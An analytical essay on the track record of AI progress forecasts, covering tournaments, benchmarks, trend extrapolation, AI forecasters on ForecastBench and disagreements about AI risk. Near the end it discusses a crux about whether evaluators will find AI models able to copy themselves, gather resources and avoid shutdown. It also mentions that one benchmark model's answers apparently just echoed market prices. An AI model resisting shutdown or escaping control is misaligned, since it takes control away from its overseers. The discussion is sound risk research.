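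It is also unclear whether the experts knew more about AI or just expected technology to move faster. On the climate questions, they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain why the experts did better on AI, worse on climate and about the same overall.

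The gap on AI questions may not last either. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave nearly identical forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year.

Comparisons between forecasting platforms rest on even fewer questions. Metaculus users predicted the June 2023 scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks more accurately than Hypermind's paid forecasters did. Two benchmarks are too few to rank the platforms, but the results show that paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts.

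### What combining forecasts can fix

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over another. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that the median in the XPT was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

Combining forecasts works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person. It does nothing about errors that everyone shares. Suppose that half of each forecaster's expected squared error comes from a mistake common to the whole group and the other half from independent individual mistakes. Averaging 25 forecasts removes 96% of the individual half, so the total falls by 48%. Averaging 100 forecasts removes 99% of it, and the total falls by 49.5%. The last 75 people contribute almost nothing. (A median behaves in much the same way.)

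Forecasters shared much of their error on AI benchmarks. Most expected too little progress, so the median forecast was also too low.

More elaborate ways of combining forecasts have had mixed results. In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all 152 of its resolved AI questions, comparing its community median with a version that gave more weight to people with good records. The weighted version also moved the combined forecast further from the middle, to correct for the caution that averaging tends to produce. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, it had a better Brier score than the community median (0.182 against 0.207). On the 88 questions about quantities and dates, it had a slightly worse CRPS (0.103 against 0.096, with each question's allowed range scaled from 0 to 1).

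One of the review's authors explained the second result in a discussion with readers. The community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and the adjustment increased that overconfidence.

### Why simple rules were hard to beat

Individual XPT forecasters did not beat either a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the group medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. It attributes the success of both methods partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

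The no-change rule does well on unlikely events because it assigns them a probability of zero. Its expected Brier score is then the event's true chance, and a forecaster who states more than twice that chance does worse on average. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecast of 3% has an expected score of 0.0103, compared with 0.0100 for the rule. If none of the events happen, the rule scores 0, the best possible score.

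Simple forecasts are hard to beat when a quantity changes slowly. If it changes by 1% a year, a forecast of no change is off by about 2% after two years, and a forecaster with a theory about what will happen can easily do worse. Extrapolating the trend removes most of that error.

A no-change forecast works less well for AI progress, because many of the quantities change quickly. If training compute doubles every six months, the forecast is too low by a factor of 16 after two years. When the question is about the best score so far, no change is the lowest sensible forecast, since a record can't fall. Anyone who forecast a score between the old record and the eventual result came closer. For the Olympiad gold medal, a no-change forecast implied a probability of zero, even lower than the superforecasters' 2.3%.

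The institute's summary does not include the two rules' results on the AI questions alone. These examples suggest that predicting no change did badly on those questions, though some forecasters may have done even worse. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was less than 5 points above the existing record, so their median may have been below it. In that case, predicting no change from the record would have been more accurate than their median forecast.

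Trend extrapolation is harder to judge, but the XPT question on training-run spending allows a rough test. Using only data up to mid-2022, before the tournament ended, Epoch AI later found that costs had grown 3.1-fold a year. The table applies that rate to two starting points that XPT participants discussed: $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $10 million for Google's PaLM in 2022.

| Forecast of the largest run's cost by the end of 2024 | Value | Error factor |
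|---|---|---|
| No change from PaLM | $10 million | 19 too low |
| XPT superforecasters | $35 million | 5.5 too low |
| XPT experts | $60 million | 3.2 too low |
| Trend from PaLM, starting in mid-2022 | About $170 million | 1.1 too low |
| Trend from GPT-3, starting in mid-2020 | About $750 million | 3.9 too high |

The outcome was $192 million at rental prices. The superforecasters and the experts both easily beat the no-change rule. A trend starting from PaLM was almost exactly right and beat both groups. A trend starting from GPT-3 was more accurate than the superforecasters but less accurate than the experts.

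### Which trend to extrapolate

The choice of period matters as much as the starting point. METR's 50% time horizon illustrates this because its growth sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. To extrapolate the later model's horizon from the earlier one's, a forecaster multiplies 60 minutes by 2^(346/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

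| Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 207 days, close to the average from 2019 to 2025 | About 190 minutes |
| Four months, a rate that several later analyses found | About 430 minutes |
| 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 | About 890 minutes |

METR measured 719 minutes. The long-run trend was too low by a factor of 3.8, while the 89-day trend was too high by a factor of 1.2.

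Forecasters in February 2025 could not have used the 89-day rate, because METR published it in January 2026, after fitting it to models that included most of the progress in question. Choosing it now means using the outcome to make the forecast. Forecasters at the time could have noticed that recent models were improving faster than the long-run average, but they would have had only a few models as evidence. Forecasters who fit a trend to a short period can detect a change of pace sooner, but they are also more likely to mistake a couple of unusually good models for such a change.

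The outcome is uncertain too, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 300 to about 4,000 minutes. The 207-day forecast falls outside that range, but the other two fall within it. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The 89-day rate predates the correction. A 20% cut would lower its forecast from 890 minutes to about 710, so the apparent overshoot may come from the change in method.

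### The Metaculus record on AI

The 2019 Metaculus tournament had many more AI questions than the XPT. Its errors cancelled out overall but varied a lot by subject. In Prieto's data, 20 of the 32 benchmark results exceeded the median forecast, compared with only 2 of 17 counts of new research papers and 2 of 10 results on computing hardware. The economic indicators also fell slightly short of the forecasts, but chance could explain the shortfall. The gap between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, except perhaps for economics.

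Many of the benchmark errors were small in absolute terms. For example, forecasters predicted the best score for June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. Their median was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. That 1.3-point gap was enough to put the result at the 97th percentile of their forecast, because they were almost certain that the record would stand. Prieto notes that the new record was not very surprising given the trend in past scores. The forecasters had in effect applied the no-change rule, too confidently, to a score that had been rising for years.

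Forecasters overestimated the number of language-processing papers in the year to January 2022. Their median forecast was about 9,580, and the actual number was 8,066. They had expected exponential growth to continue, but it slowed.

Among the hardware questions, forecasters made their largest relative error on graphics processor performance per dollar. They expected the best processor to deliver 68.8 units of performance per dollar in January 2022, but it delivered 23.2. Prieto blames supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, which drove prices up. Neither simple rule would have accounted for that increase unless someone had applied it to very recent prices.

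The tournament forecasts were only a little better than chance. Their average log score was 0.70, where 0 is chance level, and about 70% of forecasts scored above 0. Without two questions on graphics processors, the average would have been about 0.93. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Prize money evidently didn't raise the tournament forecasts to that level, though the AI questions may have been harder.

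In an earlier set of Metaculus questions, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77. This is weak evidence that a selected group does better than the entrants in an open tournament, because only 11 of the set's numerical questions had resolved and they were different from the tournament's.

Neither crowd size nor horizon made a clear difference in Prieto's analysis. Every question already had enough forecasters that more would have added little. For horizon, measured as the time from a question's closing to its resolution, he found no effect, with a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.002 points per day. Over the 550 days between the shortest and longest common horizons, either end of that interval amounts to a change of 1.1 points, which is more than the average score. Forecasts may therefore still get considerably worse at longer horizons.

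An older analysis, Dillon's (2021) *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found instead that forecasters slightly overestimated how many AI developments would happen. It covered 64 resolved questions, using the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. On the 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen, the forecasts implied that about 17 would, but only 11 did. If the probabilities were correct and the questions independent, there would be about a 2.5% chance of a count that low. The real chance was higher because AI developments tend to arrive together.

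Another 16 questions were about quantities. Eight results pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower progress. But only two fell between the forecasters' 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have. Both were counts of research papers, which Dillon thought easier to extrapolate.

The remaining seven questions asked when an event would happen, and six of those events happened earlier than forecast. But counting only events that have already happened favors early ones, and another 34 had not happened yet. Dillon corrected for this selection effect by looking at the probability the forecasters had given each of the 41 events of happening by then. Of the five events they had given at least a 75% chance, two had happened, so if anything, they had expected events too soon.

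The two analyses are compatible. Most of Dillon's yes-or-no questions resolved within a few months, and many developments don't happen in that time because nobody tries or submits the result. Prieto's benchmark questions resolved to the best published score. Metaculus' *The next five years*, an analysis of the site's longer-range AI forecasts, also found that recent benchmark records had beaten the community's expectations, though it probably drew on some of the same questions.

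The community's Brier score on Dillon's yes-or-no questions was 0.203. The no-change rule, which gives every development a 0% chance, would have scored 0.268. But someone who answered 30% to all 41 questions, roughly the share of "Yes" outcomes on Metaculus as a whole, would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the crowd. The crowd clearly knew that most developments wouldn't happen in time, but trying to tell which ones would didn't improve its score on these questions.

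Metaculus defends its record on the larger set of 64 yes-or-no questions, where the community scored 0.207. It notes that answering 50% every time scores 0.25 and that, given how uncertain the questions were, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Both points are correct, but 50% is a weak baseline when most questions resolve "No".

### AI systems as forecasters

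Since about 2024, researchers have also tested AI systems as forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. Their Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's, but a group of expert forecasters did much better. Professional forecasters also beat teams of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests that Metaculus held from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

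The strongest claim for AI systems as forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series, such as conflict statistics, economic figures and share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Using a linear extrapolation of recent improvement, the institute projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

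The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, whose software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. That system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. If the claim of parity holds, the institute's trend extrapolation predicted it a few months too late, which is a good result for a forecast about AI progress.

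The statistical evidence is weaker than "parity" may suggest. A test of whether Cassi's system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which does not show a difference but does not rule one out. The superforecasters had also made their predictions only once, in July 2024, so the institute had to compare them with AI systems statistically across different questions. It warned that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

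Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected on the same ground. It argued that comparing software that keeps improving with a two-year-old set of human forecasts is unfair (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). It also noted that one model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, a result a model could get by repeating the prices with small adjustments. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points are reasonable.

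Dominus tested the second point by treating "copy the price" as another simple rule. The table shows scores from August 2026 on the benchmark's market questions. Higher is better, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
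| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most of the baseline models' apparent skill came from the market price, and they would have scored better by copying it unchanged. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed any sign of beating it, and neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and their score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, none of which Cassi's system answered.

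None of this directly tests how well AI systems forecast AI progress. The data questions cover other subjects. The market questions come from sites that host AI questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute divides its results by source, not by subject. Good Judgment's objection concerns the human comparison and the copying of prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market.

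In the XPT, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred. An AI system that only matched them would have missed the same developments, so parity with superforecasters would not mean much on AI questions.

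## What a short-term record can show about AI trend forecasts

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2021 and 2022. Many people conclude that forecasters are probably still underestimating it, and that anyone who uses their forecasts should adjust them towards faster progress. Cotra and Piper made a version of this argument in August 2023. They expected many experts to be surprised again, above all by how much developers would spend on training runs. They were right that the XPT's spending forecasts were far too low, but their own alternative, a $1 billion run by 2025, now looks too high.

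The argument works only if forecasters' past errors were mostly in the same direction, came from enough separate cases to show a tendency, and would recur today. Applying it to AI's practical effects, or to its effects decades from now, requires further assumptions.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasts were too low in the benchmark contests of 2021 and 2022, and on the Mathematical Olympiad, training-run spending, training compute and company revenue. They were too high on robotics and game-playing in the 2016 survey of researchers, on hardware and paper counts in the Metaculus tournament, and on public concern about AI. Progress was also slower than most of the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*.

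Forecasts that were too low did not consistently miss by more than those that were too high. On spending, the XPT superforecasters were too low by a factor of 5.5, while Cotra's 2020 forecast was too high by a factor of 5.2 if "by 2025" meant the start of that year.

In the AI Digest survey, five of the seven numerical outcomes were above the median forecast. If the outcomes were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the median, five or more would be above it about 23% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of bias.

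The forecasts that were too high came mostly from individuals who already expected fast progress, while large groups of forecasters were usually too low on language models and money. The argument is therefore easier to defend if it is limited to large groups. The right adjustment also depends on whose forecast someone starts from. Adjusting towards faster progress would have made the XPT superforecasters' predictions more accurate and those in *AI 2027* less accurate.

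### Ten questions with one cause

Suppose we want to know whether a group's forecasts are biased low. Each result has a 50% chance of landing above the median forecast if the group is unbiased, and we assume an 80% chance if it is biased. A result above the median is then 1.6 times as likely if the group is biased as if it is unbiased.

Ten independent results are about 110 times (1.6¹⁰) as likely to all land above the median if the forecasts are biased as if they are not. Someone who started at even odds should then be 99% sure of bias. But if a single cause decides all ten results, such as language models improving faster than expected, the other nine add no evidence after the first. The ratio stays at 1.6, and someone who started at even odds should be only 62% sure.

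Real questions fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of forecast errors has the same correlation r, the average of n errors is as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones:

| Correlation between errors | What ten questions are worth | Limit, however many questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI forecasts, but it is probably high for benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together from model to model, perhaps because all five depend on the same capability.

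Counting rounds of forecasting is therefore safer than counting questions. Forecasts were clearly too low on language models in 2021, in the XPT in 2022, and on the LEAP panel's programming question in late 2025. The forecasts made in 2022 for June 2023 had mixed results, and the AI Digest survey was close on most benchmarks. If the other two rounds are treated as neutral, the three low rounds favour bias by about 4 to 1, which is worth taking seriously but much weaker than 110 to 1.

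If a forecaster gives an outcome a 1% chance and it happens, something was probably wrong with that forecast, even if many other questions missed for the same reason. But one extreme result can't show whether the forecaster was biased or merely overconfident. A biased forecaster should raise the central estimate, while an overconfident one should widen the range in both directions. The Metaculus forecasters in Dillon's study made errors in both directions on numerical questions, so they needed wider ranges more than higher ones.

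### Who chooses the questions

People who take rapid AI progress seriously have funded or written many of the questions. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, commissioned the Metaculus tournament and funded Steinhardt's contest. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. About half of the survey's questions were on benchmarks related to AI research.

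Picking only the fastest-moving benchmarks for a survey can't make a well-calibrated forecaster look biased, because forecasters know the questions before they answer. The choice of questions does limit how far a result applies, so a survey full of programming and mathematics tests provides little evidence about forecasts for robots or hospitals.

Choosing which results to discuss afterwards is a more serious problem. Cotra and Piper describe two of the six questions in Steinhardt's contest, MATH and MMLU, which produced the most dramatic misses. They explain in a footnote that the other four were not about language models. This selection was reasonable in an article about language models, but readers may remember the two misses as evidence about AI in general. Few people have heard about the contest's image and video tests, on which the errors were small and in opposite directions.

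Timing also affects which forecast errors get noticed. A gold medal won years earlier than forecast makes the news, but when a milestone is late, there is usually no particular day when anyone reports that it hasn't happened yet.

### Whether the bias has lasted

Even if the bias in 2021 was real, it might have disappeared since, because forecasters read about their mistakes. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts was well centred, and so were most of the AI Digest benchmark forecasts. On FrontierMath, the respondents who answered after the o3 announcement even overestimated progress.

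Applying the advice to the next forecast in a series is one way to test it. In June 2022, the best MMLU score was 10.9 points above Hypermind's forecast. Hypermind's traders then had a median forecast of 72.5% for June 2023. Adding 10.9 points would have given 83.4%, much closer to the 86.4% that GPT-4 achieved. On MATH, the 2022 forecast was 37.6 points too low. Adding that to the next year's forecast would have given an impossible score above 100%, while the actual score of 69.6% was already inside Hypermind's narrow range.

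The same adjustment would have failed on spending. Multiplying the Metaculus median of $128 million by the XPT superforecasters' error factor of 5.5 gives about $700 million, four times the figure at which the question resolved. The Metaculus forecasters knew about GPT-4 and had already made most of the correction.

Cotra and Piper report that AI researchers' forecasts were worse in AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey than in the 2016 survey it repeated. In 2022, the researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. Cotra and Piper say ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. This comparison is biased towards showing that the forecasts were too slow, because only milestones that arrived early could have been counted by then.

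The best evidence that the bias continues comes from the LEAP panel. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The clearest example is a programming test with only 15 problems, which is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Still, these experts made their forecasts in late 2025, after several years of articles about earlier forecasts being too low.

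Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more than experts have. In the XPT they expected slower AI progress than experts did, but in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* they expected models to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, superforecasters were also the most optimistic group about automated forecasting, with a median of 2028 for AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary differs greatly from the full report. If AI systems had matched superforecasters by July 2026, as the institute believes, even 2028 may prove too late.

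A bias can also reverse. Ian Turner, a reader of Cotra and Piper's article, pointed out that forecasts by the US Department of Transportation have consistently been too high, and suggested that experts find it hard to adopt a new paradigm. If forecasters are slow to notice when a trend changes, their forecasts will be too low while AI progress speeds up and too high once it slows down. A fixed correction towards faster progress would then make the forecasts worse after the slowdown.

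### Do superforecasters defer to one another?

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, suggested one reason a bias might last. Commenting on Cotra and Piper's article as kokotajlod, he called the XPT's low spending forecasts evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. In his experience they deferred to each other a lot, which he thought made sense because anyone who enters many tournaments will notice that superforecasters do well and learn to copy them.

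If he is right, taking the median of many superforecasters' forecasts removes little of their error.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants how various events before 2030 would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the eleven members of the "sceptical" group were superforecasters. The most informative question for this group was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. The median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not.

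But the people on the other side, who were all domain experts, also gave most weight to their peers. Their most informative question was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation on both sides is trust in other people's reasoning. If someone whose judgment you respect changes their mind, they have probably learned something important. This data doesn't show whether people were copying their peers or learning from them.

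The order of events in the XPT counts against Kokotajlo's explanation. The superforecasters' estimates for spending and MATH were lowest when participants were still forecasting alone and rose after discussion, so deference within the tournament can't have caused errors that were already there when discussion began.

The experts revised their spending forecasts in the wrong direction. They may have deferred to people with better forecasting records, or found the arguments about cost-cutting and scarce data convincing.

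A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which superforecasters may have learned the same habits from earlier tournaments, such as starting from historical frequencies and expecting slow change. Those habits would produce similar errors even if nobody saw anyone else's answer. To separate the two explanations, an organiser could show the group median to only half of the superforecasters, then compare the two halves' errors.

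### Benchmarks and practical use

Forecasters underestimated AI progress most consistently on tests, but test scores are easy to misinterpret. After Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark, Cotra and Piper wrote that most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. Matthew Barnett looked through the problems and replied that many, perhaps most, needed only routine calculation. The students who provided the human scores had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand, so their scores of 40% to 90% may reflect time pressure as much as difficulty. If Barnett is right, forecasters did underestimate the models, but the gain in mathematical ability was smaller than it appeared from the score.

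Epoch AI raises the same doubt about RE-Bench, which tests skills used in AI research. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. A model could therefore do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate research. Ramez Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google support this doubt, since they put performance on the companies' own work far below benchmark-based estimates.

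This gap explains why two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for general AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for a date several decades away. A main difference between them is how much they think benchmarks show, so high scores that arrive on schedule won't settle their disagreement.

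The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support him, with one big exception, AI companies' revenue. By that measure, AI became useful faster than either side expected.

Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks because a developer can't raise it by training a model on the test. But it measures total customer spending, which can grow because more people use AI for the same simple jobs. It also provides little information about whether those customers get more done. The revenue result is good evidence that demand exceeded the forecasts, but weaker evidence that AI could do harder work than forecasters thought.

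### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

Some people would like to use the short-term record to decide whom to believe about the distant future. The XPT seems to offer a way to do this, because experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred and were also more worried about the long term. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that experts estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while superforecasters estimated 1%.

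The link disappears when one compares individuals. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

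This result is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. Even with all 169 participants included, a correlation would have to be above about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Noise in the accuracy scores also makes a real correlation look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. Few of the 38 resolved questions were about AI, so the scores are weak evidence of who is good at forecasting AI.

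In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025. Epoch AI found that their forecasts were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this to happen later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year of outcomes therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s.

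Research on politics suggests that the answer may differ by subject. *Long range subjective probability* scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage. The experts' better results on AI in the XPT might therefore be a hopeful sign. But the study's questions were deliberately limited to things that change slowly, so it is an uncertain guide to AI.

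### How much a near-term answer would change

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find short-term questions that would settle a long-term disagreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, in what they call an adversarial collaboration. They asked the participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

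The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, they were at 0.12% and 20%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well.

They then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and explain it using the pair in the middle of the ranking, to whom they give the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

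| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

A positive finding would widen the gap between the two, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's view would hardly change. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, so the expected change depends on how likely that is. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22.2% chance of a positive finding. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than the initial gap of almost 23.

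The report itself gives 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.22, or 5.35% of the original gap. The percentage comes from a measure based on log scores, not from simple weighting. The summary rounds these figures to about 1 point out of 20.

Even that small change depends on whose probabilities are used as weights. A consistent forecaster's two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability she gives each finding, must average to her current estimate. Yael's do, since 31.5% of 30.5 plus 68.5% of 19.4 is 22.9. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points under her probabilities. It falls to 20.9 under Blake's, because he thinks the finding that would raise her estimate is less likely. The reported figure is a compromise between the two.

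The same rule limits how far sceptics can expect to move. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't, without inconsistency, give more than a one-in-ten chance of it rising to 1%. They might still change their minds a lot after an event they consider very unlikely. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

The result concerns one question at a time. The researchers did not ask how people would respond if several surprises came together, so all the evidence available by 2030 could close more than a twentieth of the gap. They also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and people may be poor judges of what would change their minds.

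The weakest cruxes are more relevant to trend forecasts because they are close to the questions that most near-term AI forecasters try to answer. On either side, the median person's view did not depend on whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by 2030, or whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year. Progress in coding also made no difference to the median sceptic.

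The two sides already agreed about much of the technology. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

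Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute says the results may then show which side forecasts AI better over several years. It leaves open how much to trust that side's forecasts for 2100.
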